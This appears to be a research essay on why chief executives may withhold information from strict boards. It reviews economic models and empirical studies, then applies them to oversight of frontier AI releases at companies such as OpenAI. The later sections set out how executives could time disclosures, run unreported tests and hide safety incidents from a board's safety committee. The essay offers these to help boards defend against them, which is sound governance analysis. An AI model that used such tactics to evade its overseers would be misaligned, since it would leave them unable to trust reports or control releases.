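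The owners can do equally well with neutral directors if the board can bind itself in advance. A neutral board would like to invest 0.3 after a discouraging hint and 0.7 after an encouraging one. Instead, it commits to letting the executive choose only 0.35 or 0.75. An executive with a discouraging hint would ideally invest 0.55, halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by lying. The company overspends by 0.05 whichever hint the executive has, as it did with the friendly board.

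So far the directors have relied entirely on the executive. If they can also investigate, they work harder at it the more they stand to lose by not knowing. In this example, directors with the same equity stake put in 19% more effort when they expect no useful answer from the executive than when they expect the truth.

This extra effort makes a hostile board worthwhile when the executive is poorly informed. At q = 0.55, a truthful report is worth only 0.00125, and for some levels of executive bias the owners choose a board just hostile enough to make the executive's report worthless. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu cited OpenAI's brief removal of its chief executive as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship.

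*The value of board commitment* concludes that owners never want a friendly board if the board can bind itself to rules on how much the executive may invest, because those rules already draw out the executive's information. When the executive's bias is moderate, the permitted amounts depend on the executive's preferences, so more hostile directors investigate harder without distorting those amounts further. But a board can only bind itself to rules it can enforce, and rules are easier to enforce for spending on buildings and equipment than for intangible investments.

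Directors also differ in what they are good at finding. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, divide a board of fixed size into monitors, who try to uncover what the executive already knows, and advisers, who look for facts that the executive doesn't have. When the executive's bias is small, owners leave the decision with the executive and replace advisers with monitors as the bias grows. Once the bias is large enough, they give the decision to the board and replace some monitors with advisers, because a board that decides can make full use of what its advisers find. If the bias grows further, the executive's reports become so vague that the owners add monitors again.

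A strongly biased executive may want more monitors on the board than the owners do. A board made up mostly of monitors has few advisers, so it has fewer ideas of its own and is more likely to leave the decision with the executive. An executive who welcomes strict-looking directors may therefore be trying to keep control. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng report this result in *Board composition and CEO power* (2014) and warn that regulations meant to strengthen monitoring can do harm.

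Directors' expertise can also discourage executives from consulting them. Isaka (2016), in *When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?*, adapted the friendly-boards model to compare directors who bring outside knowledge with directors who know only what insiders know. In this model, executives may avoid consulting the better-informed board because they fear it will reject their plans, and owners may then do better with the less-informed one.

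When the executive still has to design the study, the threat of an investigation is another way for directors to get a better report. *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) models directors who can put in effort to learn more than the report contains. The executive can't control what they would find, and so makes the report just informative enough that they never investigate. The directors would get a worse report if they couldn't investigate.

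### Facts that the executive can prove

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how silence can reveal bad news. Suppose a product test produces a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the directors know that the executive has the result. The executive wants them to think as well of the product as possible, and can show them the test report but can't forge one.

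If the directors assumed that silent executives had an average score of 50, every executive with a higher score would show the report. The silent executives would then have scores of 50 or below, or 25 on average, so those with more than 25 would show their reports too. The reasoning repeats until only an executive with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing the report. Economists call this unravelling, and it leads the directors to treat silence as the worst possible news.

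In this setting, a strict board learns as much as a lenient one. An executive with a score of 10 may fear the board's reaction, but the board will react even more harshly if the executive withholds the score.

In both of Adams and Ferreira's models, too, the executive can prove what they know, yet may still stay silent. In the published model, this is because any fault in the medical device gives the executive the same reason to keep quiet, so silence doesn't reveal which fault exists and the directors can't infer the worst from it.

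The 2003 draft includes a limited form of unravelling. Its executive can report only good or bad conditions. If an executive who sees good conditions would gain by reporting them, the board can infer from silence that conditions look bad. The board therefore learns both kinds of news as long as the executive would gain by sharing one of them.

Ronald Dye (1985) identified an exception to unravelling. If the directors aren't sure that the executive has a result, perhaps because they don't know whether anyone has run the test, an executive with a bad score can pass for one with no score.

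The executive's cut-off is the score that the directors would guess if they heard nothing. Above it, showing the report improves their opinion, and below it silence is better. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the executive has one with probability h, the executive hides every score below

√(1 − h) / (1 + √(1 − h))

When the directors think there is almost certainly nothing to report, the executive can hide results across nearly the whole lower half of the scale. This range shrinks as the directors become more confident that a result exists (as h rises), and it disappears when they are certain.

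This formula doesn't include the board's strictness. A harsher response to low scores makes an executive with a bad result more eager to hide it, but it also means that an executive who stays silent suffers more from the directors' suspicion. These effects cancel out if the board responds only to its best estimate of the score. To get executives to disclose more, the directors need to know which results exist.

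These arguments apply to evidence that directors can check and rank from good to bad, such as a test score, but not to an executive's hunch that the test missed something. They also depend on somebody having run the test. *Biased Boards* describes a 2012 model by Doron Levit that combines Dye's approach with an executive who must first make an effort to learn anything. In that model, a hostile board can help by making the executive try harder.

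### When strict monitoring reduces disclosure

Strict monitoring reduces disclosure when three conditions all hold. First, by speaking, the executive risks a better-informed attempt to overrule them or a check on their judgment, which silence would avoid. Second, the directors can't distinguish an executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report, or can't penalize silence. Third, the executive values control over the decision, or keeping the job, more than the board's help, which becomes more likely as advice from other sources improves.

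If any one of these conditions fails, the directors can be strict without hearing less. An executive may share information with any board if he or she has a large shareholding, knows that the directors are waiting for a particular test result, or expects a penalty if they later discover the concealment. Binding rules can also keep an executive truthful with directors who are not friendly, provided the two sides don't disagree too much. And if the executive still has to find out the answer, a demanding board may get a better report than a friendly one.

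A board may readily dismiss executives yet not know which tests the company has run. An executive who reports to such a board has good reason to withhold safety information and can do so easily.

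## What studies of ordinary companies show

Nobody keeps a record of what chief executives decide not to tell their boards. Minutes cover what people said in a meeting, and most companies keep even those private. Adams and Ferreira expected their prediction about disclosure to be hard to test. Most later researchers have inferred what directors probably knew from things outsiders can see, such as profits, takeovers and share prices. Some of the results fit the theory, but busy directors or complicated businesses could explain many of them equally well.

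### The problem of measuring silence

A clean test would need to establish what each executive knew, what the board heard, and how willing the directors were to overrule executives. It would also need boards to differ in strictness for reasons unrelated to company performance, which they usually don't. Companies often add outside directors after performing badly, so a simple comparison can make those directors look like the cause of the poor performance that led to their appointment.

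Another difficulty for researchers is that owners in the friendly-boards model often choose a board just friendly enough that the executive keeps sharing information. If real owners do the same, strict boards will mostly oversee executives who have little reason to hide anything, and a researcher may find full disclosure under both strict and friendly boards. The withholding that the model predicts would appear mainly at companies forced to have a stricter board than their owners would have chosen.

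The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted rules requiring most listed companies to have a majority-independent board. Many companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders or remove insiders, so researchers can compare the two groups before and after the rules changed. However, the rules defined independence only by directors' formal ties, whereas in the model it means willingness to oppose the chief executive.

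### Boards that monitor intensely

American boards do much of their monitoring through three committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the compensation committee oversees executives' pay, and the nominating committee proposes new directors. In *The costs of intense board monitoring* (2011), Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash treated a board's monitoring as intense if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 1998 to 2006. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, 48% of S&P 1500 companies met this definition in 2000, 65% in 2004 and 61% in 2011.

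These boards did supervise better. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after weak results, they gave executives less excess pay, and their companies' managers used less accounting discretion to adjust reported earnings.

But the same companies did worse in areas where directors' advice ought to help. Their acquisitions performed worse and took longer to complete. They invested less in research and development, and their patents were of lower quality. To weigh the gains against the losses, Faleye and colleagues used Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. It was significantly lower under intense monitoring, and the damage was greater at companies that needed more advice.

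An earlier draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), estimates the size of these effects from 10,636 annual observations of companies outside finance and utilities. When a company with an intensely monitoring board announced an acquisition, the return to its shareholders was 1.5 percentage points lower than at other companies. With such a board, firm value was about 2 points lower at companies with simple businesses and little need for advice, and about 12 points lower at companies with complex businesses.

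The draft attributes these results to directors running out of time, rather than to closely watched executives no longer confiding in their boards. A director who joins a second committee at the same company gains little extra pay or prestige, and so is unlikely to work many more hours. The committee work therefore takes time away from advising, especially as directors who fear lawsuits have a reason to put oversight first. In a survey published by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles in 2007, 84% of directors said they were, at least to some extent, spending more time on monitoring and less on strategy.

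Two other findings in the draft also suggest that time is the problem. The loss of value was smaller on larger boards, which can share the work more widely. And value rose with the number of independent directors who sat on none of the three committees, provided they had served for more than a year. An executive who feared being overruled would gain little from having such directors around, because they vote with everyone else. (They might still be useful confidants, like the advisers on a two-tier board, so this doesn't rule out withholding.)

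The results on innovation come closer to the theory. Faleye and colleagues argue that a chief executive will take on risky research only if the board seems supportive, and that intense monitoring can destroy that impression. The executive fears the board, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, but responds by choosing safer projects, which the board may know all about. The study is therefore good evidence that heavy monitoring can harm a company, but weak evidence that the harm comes from executives withholding information.

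### Outsiders at companies that are hard to understand

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the new rules to test whether the value of outside directors depends on how easily they can learn about the company. They couldn't measure what directors knew, so they looked at stock market analysts, who are also outsiders. They classed a company as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts differed widely, or if the forecasts proved wrong. They then compared how performance changed from 2000 to 2005 at companies that had to change their boards and at companies that did not.

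Across all companies, adding outsiders had no clear effect on average, because two large effects in opposite directions offset each other. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports these effects for the quarter of companies where information was easiest to get and the quarter where it was hardest to get. The table shows the change associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors.

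| Measure of performance | Information cheapest | Information most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's q | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual stock return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

Because regulators imposed the changes, poor performance is unlikely to have caused them. This makes the study some of the best evidence that a board of ill-informed outsiders can damage a company. It is much weaker evidence about why the outsiders were ill-informed. Executives may have withheld information, as the friendly-boards model predicts when the information gap is wide, or they may have answered every question honestly and still been unable to make a complicated business clear to people who visited a few times a year.

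Duchin and colleagues also found that directors' expertise, as measured by financial training, academic posts and jobs at other companies, had no significant effect on performance. Tung takes this as a hint that directors' monitoring matters more than their advice. If so, executives have less to gain from consulting the board than Adams and Ferreira assume in their model. Executives would then be more likely to stay silent under a strict board, but a friendly board would also be less valuable.

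Analysts are also a rough stand-in for directors. Tung points out that directors have far more access than analysts, so a company that confuses analysts may be clear to its own board. Executives can also affect the accuracy of analysts' forecasts by giving them better or worse guidance.

*The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board* (Faleye, 2015) examines which insiders the board can hear from. Many American companies now have boards on which the chief executive is the only employee. The share of such companies in the study's sample rose from 36% in 1998 to 70% in 2011. OpenAI has the same arrangement.

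Faleye found that these companies earned a return on assets 0.78 percentage points lower than others, against an average of 9.7%, and had a Tobin's q 4.2% lower. He attributed this partly to lost information. When the finance chief or head of research sits on the board, the other directors can hear from them regularly without the chief executive filtering what they say. The figures give this explanation some support. At companies that had little need for outside advice and whose projects were hard for outsiders to judge, the shortfall was 0.88 points in return on assets and 5.6% in Tobin's q, compared with 0.47 points and 1.4% elsewhere.

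These companies lost more than information. Chief executives promoted from within did worse in their first two years if they had never sat on the board, and then caught up. The companies chose this structure themselves, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on the new rules, although Faleye ran many checks for reverse causation.

If the explanation is right, making a board more independent on paper can leave it more dependent on one person for information. Some chief executives may want that. Faleye cites research on 250 large companies by Joseph and co-authors, who found that companies were more likely to adopt these boards when this suited a chief executive who was powerful enough to insist. They concluded that such executives wanted to be the main link between the company and its outside directors and to face fewer challenges from colleagues.

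### What outside directors know

*Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) comes closest to measuring what directors know. Renée Adams also co-wrote the friendly-boards model. The paper examines committees made up entirely of outside directors, which accounted for 25% of director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010.

The reasoning comes from a 1997 theory by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An executive who sits on a committee shares its formal authority and has reason to inform the other members, while one who attends only by invitation has no vote and can influence the decision only through what they choose to tell its members.

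Adams and colleagues tested this by looking at outside directors' purchases of their own company's shares, which directors have to disclose. If investors think the directors have inside knowledge, the share price should rise on the news, and if the directors do have it, the shares should do well afterwards. As boards shifted more of their meetings into outsider-only committees, the price reaction weakened and the shares directors bought performed worse over the medium term. Both changes suggest that the directors had become less well informed.

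Company decisions seemed to suffer too. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of meetings held in these committees was associated with a 0.72% poorer market reaction when the company announced an acquisition. An increase the size of the one around the time of Sarbanes-Oxley was associated with a 2.49% fall in Tobin's q. When Adams and colleagues measured committees' authority by their stated responsibilities instead of their meetings, the fall was only 0.45%, so the estimate depends heavily on the measure.

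This is better evidence of withholding than the studies of performance alone provide, because directors' share purchases depend on what they know. Withholding is still an inference. Outside directors who spend more time in committee meetings have less time with executives, and may learn less even from executives who are willing to talk. In the years after Enron, directors may also have become more careful about trading on what they knew.

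### Directors with social ties to the chief executive

In a 2009 study that Tung describes, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim considered directors' friendliness with the chief executive as well as their formal independence. For Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2005, they checked whether each director had any of five things in common with the chief executive: time at the same university, military service, region of origin, academic discipline and industry. They counted a director with two or more in common as socially dependent on the chief executive.

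Boards with a majority of conventionally independent directors paid chief executives about as much as other boards did. But where most directors were both conventionally and socially independent, total pay was $3.3 million lower on average, against a sample average of $12.8 million. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were also less likely to lose their jobs.

Hwang and Kim found that the extra pay associated with social ties was followed by worse operating performance in later years. They had considered the possibility that companies with difficult businesses need sociable boards for their advice and have to pay their chief executives more anyway, but in that case the extra pay should have been followed by good results. The finding weakens the use of Adams and Ferreira's model as a general argument for friendly boards. It is consistent with the model itself, in which a friendly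 board is worth having only if it receives enough extra information. Many analysts follow these very large companies, so the extra information may not have been valuable enough to justify a friendly board.

Breno Schmidt's *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015) tested both sides of the trade-off, also using social ties as a sign of friendliness. When a company announced an acquisition, investors responded better to a friendly board if the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse if the company needed more monitoring. This matches the model's prediction more closely than most of the evidence does. Executives may consult friends more openly, as the model suggests, but friends may also give more useful advice because they understand each other better.

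### Inside the boardroom

Very few researchers have been able to see what boards do. *What do boards really do?* analyses the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, in which directors received an update or made a decision on 2,459 items. These boards depended heavily on what management brought them. Directors saw more than one option in only about 1% of cases. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues, and took some initiative on about another 8%.

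Most individual items therefore went through quietly, but in 63% of meetings the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or failed to back the chief executive on at least one item. About two-thirds of the issues concerned supervision. The chief executive attended nearly every board and committee meeting, even though the law barred chief executives from being directors of these companies. Directors who wanted to ask whether they were hearing everything would usually have had to ask in front of the chief executive.

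Minutes can't show whether these chief executives withheld anything. If an executive presents one proposal and the directors approve it, the minutes look the same whether the executive told them everything relevant or left out the worst of it. Minutes also leave out conversations outside board meetings, where an executive might warn a friendly chair about a problem or persuade a director to drop a question. The companies were also unusual, in that the Israeli state wholly owned nine of the eleven and ministers chose the directors.

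The minutes show that studies that count public dismissals miss some of the strictest actions boards take. In at least two cases, the board had clearly forced out the chief executive, but outsiders could not have known.

Surveys can cover more companies than studies of board minutes can. For *The Inner Workings of the Board*, De Haas, Ferreira and Kirchmaier (2019) surveyed 130 current and former non-executive directors of companies in 27 emerging markets. Directors who felt local law gave them enough power were less likely to vote against proposals, and their boards played a larger part in strategy. De Haas and colleagues suggest that legal backing lets directors concentrate on giving advice.

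The survey results fit two explanations. Powerful directors may rarely need to fight with managers, which would be encouraging because a board could then be both strong and well informed. But managers who face powerful directors may also bring them only the proposals that are sure to pass. The directors were describing their own conduct, and they were probably more alike in outlook than a random group would be, because the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had nominated all of them.

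### Evidence that independence increases openness

The strongest evidence against a simple link between strict monitoring and withheld information comes from Armstrong, Core and Guay's *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (2014). Like Duchin and colleagues, they used the new American rules, but they studied what companies disclosed instead of how they performed. Their sample had up to 1,849 companies, depending on the test. The average proportion of independent directors rose from 40% to 58% by 2004 among companies that did not comply in 2000, but only from 72% to 74% among those that already complied.

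Armstrong and colleagues' main measure comes from share trading. Dealers buy shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. Part of the difference protects them from losses to customers who know more about the company than they do, and researchers can estimate that part from trading records. It should shrink if a company keeps fewer secrets from the market. Armstrong and colleagues found that the average required increase in board independence reduced that part by about 6%. The companies' managers also published earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. The quality of the accounts, measured by how closely accounting adjustments matched later cash flows, did not change significantly.

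Many other reforms took effect in the same years, and any of them might have made companies more open. Armstrong and colleagues therefore studied 328 companies in which a single owner or group held a majority of the votes. These companies had to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley but were exempt from the stock exchanges' rule requiring a majority of independent directors. The researchers matched them with similar companies that were not exempt. If the other reforms had caused the improvement, both groups should have improved equally. But the companies without an exemption improved more on the trading measure and gained more analysts. Differences on several other measures were in the same direction but too small to be conclusive.

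The improvement was larger at companies that met the requirement by adding outsiders than at those that did so by removing insiders. Companies that complied late also appear to have started becoming more open before their boards changed. Capable outsiders may refuse to join a board if they can't see what is happening in the company, so an executive who has to recruit them may have to share more information first. The friendly-boards model leaves out this effect because, in the model, directors join regardless of what they expect to be told.

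How much this counts against the theory depends on how closely what executives tell the market matches what they tell the board. Armstrong and colleagues used only public measures, partly because they, too, expected managers to keep damaging information from directors. Auditors, regulators and analysts all check what a company publishes, and executives face consequences for public errors, so a director may trust a published forecast more than a private briefing. A chief executive could give investors better forecasts and still not tell the board about a fault in an unfinished product.

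The study also found some evidence that managers resisted the required change. Their forecasts became less precise after it at companies where insiders owned at least a fifth of the shares, or where more of the independent directors had joined during the chief executive's tenure. Armstrong and colleagues had predicted that managers with such a secure hold on the company would be better able to withhold information. But they found no similar effect on their other measures and called the support for this prediction modest.

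These results make the evidence from directors' share purchases harder to interpret. A director's purchase is informative only if the director knows more than the market. If companies became more open to the market after the reforms, that advantage would have shrunk even if executives told directors as much as before. Adams and colleagues may therefore have partly mistaken greater openness to the market for poorer communication inside the board.

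These findings are easier to reconcile with the damage that Duchin and colleagues found. A 6% improvement is small compared with the differences between companies, so a company that was very hard to understand in 2000 would still have been hard to understand afterwards. A 2007 draft of their paper reported that, over the period, fewer than 2% of companies moved between the group that was hardest to understand and the group that was easiest. Directors at the most opaque companies can therefore still be making decisions they don't understand, even if every company becomes slightly more open.

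### How strong each link is

The claim that strict monitoring leads executives to withhold information is plausible but unproven. None of these studies documents an executive withholding something from a strict board that they would have told a friendlier one. Directors' share trades and the vaguer forecasts of well-protected managers both fit the claim, but each has another reasonable explanation. The better evidence suggests that companies with more independent boards give those boards, or at least their shareholders, more of the information that outsiders can check, such as earnings forecasts. If strict monitoring does make executives withhold more, they are more likely to withhold facts that nobody outside management could verify or would know to ask about, and the measures used in these studies would not detect that.

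The claim that uninformed boards make worse decisions has better support. Adding outside directors at opaque companies did a lot of harm, and it followed a change that the companies had not chosen. But this finding doesn't show why the boards were uninformed. Executives may have withheld information, but it may also have been lost on its way up through the company, or the business may have been too complex for outsiders to understand. A company that blamed withholding and appointed friendlier directors might get a board that knew no more than the old one and objected less.

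The new rules did not hurt the average company, which limits how widely one can apply the theory that strict boards do harm by making executives withhold information. Either most executives kept sharing information, or better monitoring made up for what they withheld. To find out which, researchers would need companies' internal records and board minutes. These seldom become public together except in lawsuits and official investigations, which usually cover one company at a time, after something has gone wrong.

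## What the theory predicts for capability results and safety incidents

Each quantity in Adams and Ferreira's model has a counterpart at an AI company. Public documents establish some of these matches, but others are judgments, and the predictions can't be more certain than the matches they depend on.

### The model's quantities at an AI company

The control benefits, b, come mainly from deciding when to train a model further and when to release it. The Preparedness Framework shows that OpenAI's leadership makes this decision, but how much executives value that control is a matter of judgment. They probably value it highly, because release dates affect revenue, fundraising and the company's standing against its rivals. But b measures the value of control relative to the executive's own stake in getting the decision right. A chief executive who believes that a careless release could kill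 people has a very large stake, and therefore a low b, however much they enjoy being in charge.

The bias, g, is how much earlier the executive would like to release a model than the directors would. There is good evidence of commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". The claim that this pressure moves executives more than directors is a judgment. Kolter testified in court that the SSC had formally asked for a delay twice, so the SSC and the executives have sometimes wanted different dates, though he also said that nobody pushed back. Directors whose own companies buy from OpenAI may want a release as much as the executive does.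 In that case g is small and the executive can safely tell them everything, but they are unlikely to object to what they hear.

The evidence for a wide information gap, c, is stronger. Chen said that capabilities had grown faster than OpenAI expected. If they surprised the people training the models, part-time directors can hardly keep up without help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that expose weak safeguards. That warning is about disclosure outside the company, but the same results could embarrass an executive in front of the board. In the earlier example, a gap of 1% was enough to favour a friendly board over a strict one that would be told nothing. The gap at an AI company is surely larger, although nobody has measured it.

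Executives' need for the board's advice is harder to estimate. When OpenAI made the SSC independent in 2024, its members were Kolter, who heads a university machine learning department; a technology chief executive; a retired general; and a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano has since joined them. This committee understands the technology better than most boards would. But executives can also ask their own researchers and AI systems, and the board's advice matters only if it is better than what those sources provide. How much better it is remains a matter of judgment, and the model's predictions are very sensitive to it.

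In the earlier example, the board's advice reduced the executive's typical error from fifteen weeks to under seven, which gave a cut-off of 0.42 at b = 10. Suppose the company's staff can cut the error to nine weeks on their own, and a board that hasn't heard the news can't consult them. If the board's advice is as good as before, the cut-off falls to about 0.08, so a chief executive with excellent staff would confide only in a very friendly board.

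On strictness (I), the SSC's power to halt a release is on record, and its two formal requests show that it is willing to intervene. Outsiders can't calculate how often it does so, because OpenAI hasn't said how many releases the committee reviewed. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with that opinion would presumably vote to stop a release if the evidence called for it, but this too is a judgment.

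### Capability results

A capability result comes from a planned test, so directors know roughly when to expect it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the Anthropic policy then in force. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided to deploy a model, they had to share the decision and the underlying Capability Report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. A director who gets a release decision without a report will notice that it is missing and, by the unravelling argument, has reason to assume the worst. We should therefore expect executives to disclose capability results, though they can still choose when to report a result, how to describe it and which tests to run.

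A rule that the report must arrive before release doesn't set how far in advance. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models someone who receives one piece of evidence about a changing situation. If the evidence is dated, they disclose good news immediately and withhold bad news until it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the current situation.

Suppose a safeguard breaks once every ten months on average, and staff take an average of two and a half months to repair it. In the long run it works 80% of the time. If the board receives a report that the safeguard was broken a months ago, the chance that it works now is

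0.8 × (1 − e^(−a/2))

If directors who have heard nothing are 60% confident in the safeguard, the executive does best to hold the report for about 2.8 months. By then the executive can tell the board that staff have probably fixed the failure, but the board has been making decisions without knowing about it. In the full model, the directors' confidence also changes while they wait.

Executives also have discretion in how they describe a result. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A low score on some tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't establish one. This is scientifically sound, but it also lets an executive truthfully describe a worrying score as a reason for more testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio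 benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests varied considerably. It recommends that developers describe what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion. A board could ask for that description before the test, when the results can't yet influence it.

The choice of tests is the hardest of these for directors to see. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who commits to one public test but can then run others privately and reveal only the flattering results. Their numerical example can be applied to a release decision. Suppose the directors halt a release if they think the chance that the model is safe is below one third, allow it without restrictions if the chance is above two thirds, and otherwise allow it with restrictions. The planned test leaves them at one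 half, so they choose restrictions. The executive then privately runs a second test that shows whether the model is safe. If it is safe, the executive shows the directors the result and they allow an unrestricted release. If it is dangerous, the executive withholds the result, and the company releases the model with restrictions, although the directors would have halted the release had they known.

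Directors who suspect this can protect themselves only by being harsher to everyone. In this example, once they think it more likely than not that the executive ran a second test, they should halt the release if they hear nothing further, even though there may have been no second test. Dai and colleagues show that the problem disappears if directors know how many extra tests the executive could have run, because the executive can then prove that nothing is missing by showing them all. Legal duties to report have not solved the problem in medicine. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, of which only about 41% reported on time.

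### Safety incidents

Safety incidents happen unpredictably, so directors who hear nothing can't tell whether an executive is hiding one or none occurred. In Dye's model, this uncertainty protects executives who stay silent.

Suppose the directors think there is a 20% chance of a serious incident in any quarter, and that executives learn of every incident but report only half. Over 100 quarters, the directors would expect 20 incidents and 10 reports. Executives would be hiding an incident in 10 of the 90 quarters without a report. When the directors hear nothing, they should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that an incident occurred that quarter from 20% to 10 in 90, or about 11%, even if executives are in fact hiding one.

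Using the same figures, suppose a planned test has a 20% chance of a bad result and executives report half of the bad results. If one good result in ten is late for innocent reasons, then in 100 tests directors are left waiting for 10 bad results and 8 good ones. A missing result therefore has a 56% chance of being bad, compared with 20% before the test.

| Share of bad news that executives report | Chance of an incident after silence | Chance of a bad test result after silence |
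|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 71% |
| Half | 11% | 56% |
| Nine-tenths | 2% | 20% |

Silence about incidents reassures directors most when they trust the executive. An executive known for candour can therefore hide one incident very effectively, but risks losing that reputation. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) models this trade-off in companies' reporting to investors. Managers can remain completely candid if news is rare enough. When it arrives more often, they stop being candid as a compulsory reporting date approaches, and tend to hide slightly bad news. Fear of lawsuits may still make them disclose very bad news.

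The chance of a hidden incident also grows with each quiet quarter. If executives report half of all incidents and the quarters are independent, there is a 38% chance that a year without reports conceals at least one incident. Directors learn only slowly whether they can trust the executive. A director who starts out 90% sure that the executive reports everything, and sees a 10% chance that they report nothing, should still be 79% sure after a silent year.

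The 20% figure is only an illustration, and it may be much too low. The six incidents that Fried and Sabin described in September 2026 had occurred since October 2025. If directors think there is an 80% chance of an incident each quarter, silence lowers their estimate only to 67%, which gives them good reason to ask questions. Publicity about past incidents therefore makes new ones harder to hide, because it raises the directors' initial estimate.

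Silence about an incident should also last longer, because no release date or briefing forces the executive to disclose it. An executive can wait until staff have investigated and fixed the problem, and few people would call that concealment. The delay may be longest where nobody records when an incident happened. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a sender who cares mostly about the near future may hold undated bad news for a very long time and then release it in bursts, because the audience can't tell whether the problem is old or current. A board that receives reports of several incidents in one briefing should ask for the date of each.

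### Why executives might speak anyway

An executive who wants roughly what the board wants has little to gain from withholding information. If the executive in the worked example has a bias of 0.02 instead of 0.05, they tell even a fully independent board everything, although they value control just as highly. OpenAI's leaders have sometimes behaved like this. In September 2026 the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns among its own researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC, the rest of the board and the leadership took the risks. He also said that his joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. Outsiders can easily verify an announced delay, but it shows little about what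 executives tell directors when no announcement follows. Even an executive who shares the board's aims may hide a mistake to keep their job.

Executives may also expect the news to get out. Suppose an executive gains G if an incident stays secret and loses L if it is exposed. Keeping quiet is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of exposure is below G/(G + L). If L is three times G, that limit is 25%. If each person who knows about the incident has an independent 1% chance of telling a director or a journalist, the chance of exposure passes 25% once 29 people know. Many more people than that would probably know about a serious incident at a large AI company, and an outside victim may go public first, as Hugging Face did. A minor incident that a few engineers fixed in an afternoon is much easier to keep quiet.

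This is a good reason not to expect executives to hide a catastrophe for long. The argument is weaker for near misses, because they cause no harm that outsiders could notice. A board that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs to hear about near misses.

### Six predictions

These predictions are about what executives tell directors, so any test of them should measure time from when an executive learns of the problem. Otherwise, information lost on its way up to executives would look like information they withheld.

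1. Executives report incidents later when a report could halt a release. If reports in the weeks before a planned release reach the board as quickly as reports at other times, the theory has failed its most direct test. Longer delays would support it only weakly, because staff are also busiest before a release.

2. Directors hear about incidents later than about equally serious capability results, and more often from someone other than the chief executive. Similar delays for both would suggest that having a scheduled test matters less than the theory implies.

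3. Good capability results reach the board faster than bad ones. It would count against this if both took equally long, once one allows for the extra checking that a surprising result needs.

4. The incidents that executives withhold are mostly minor, internal and already fixed. A record of executives hiding severe incidents with outside victims just as often would mean that fear of exposure has little influence on them.

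5. Where the board is strict, executives run more tests that it never hears about. A full list of tests that matched the board's papers would be evidence against this. Gregor and Michaeli's model points the other way on test design, since a demanding board gets more informative studies there, so a researcher should check both the quality of the tests and the number that went unreported.

6. If a board gains power to stop releases but no new sources of information, executives volunteer less. The prediction fails if unprompted reports become more frequent after such a change, provided that incidents have not become more frequent too.

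Outsiders can't run most of these tests today. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish how it kept the SSC informed as staff discovered incidents, and what the committee did in response. An answer that included dates would help test at least the first two predictions.

### What a board could change

The theory suggests four ways to encourage executives to disclose more. The simplest is to soften monitoring by appointing friendlier directors, which cost the owners almost nothing in the earlier example. But the model includes only the owners' losses. If an AI company releases a dangerous model, many of the people it harms may have no connection with the company, so a lenient board could do far more harm than the example suggests. Directors could soften their response more narrowly by agreeing in advance that an incident reported within two days leads to a short review rather than an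 open-ended halt. They would find it hard to keep to that agreement after a frightening report.

A company can instead narrow the information gap. A complete register of tests would address the problem that Dai and colleagues describe, and a dated incident log would stop executives from passing off a current problem as an old one. OpenAI has proposed safety documentation for frontier training runs that would cover investigations of misalignment incidents. If directors received these documents, they would know when to expect news of incidents and could notice if it didn't arrive.

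Outside reviewers can help even when their findings stay private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an agreement under which a developer could block publication of a review but would still have to disclose its purpose and dates. If the same rule applied inside a company, the board would learn that a review had taken place, and directors could then ask for the result.

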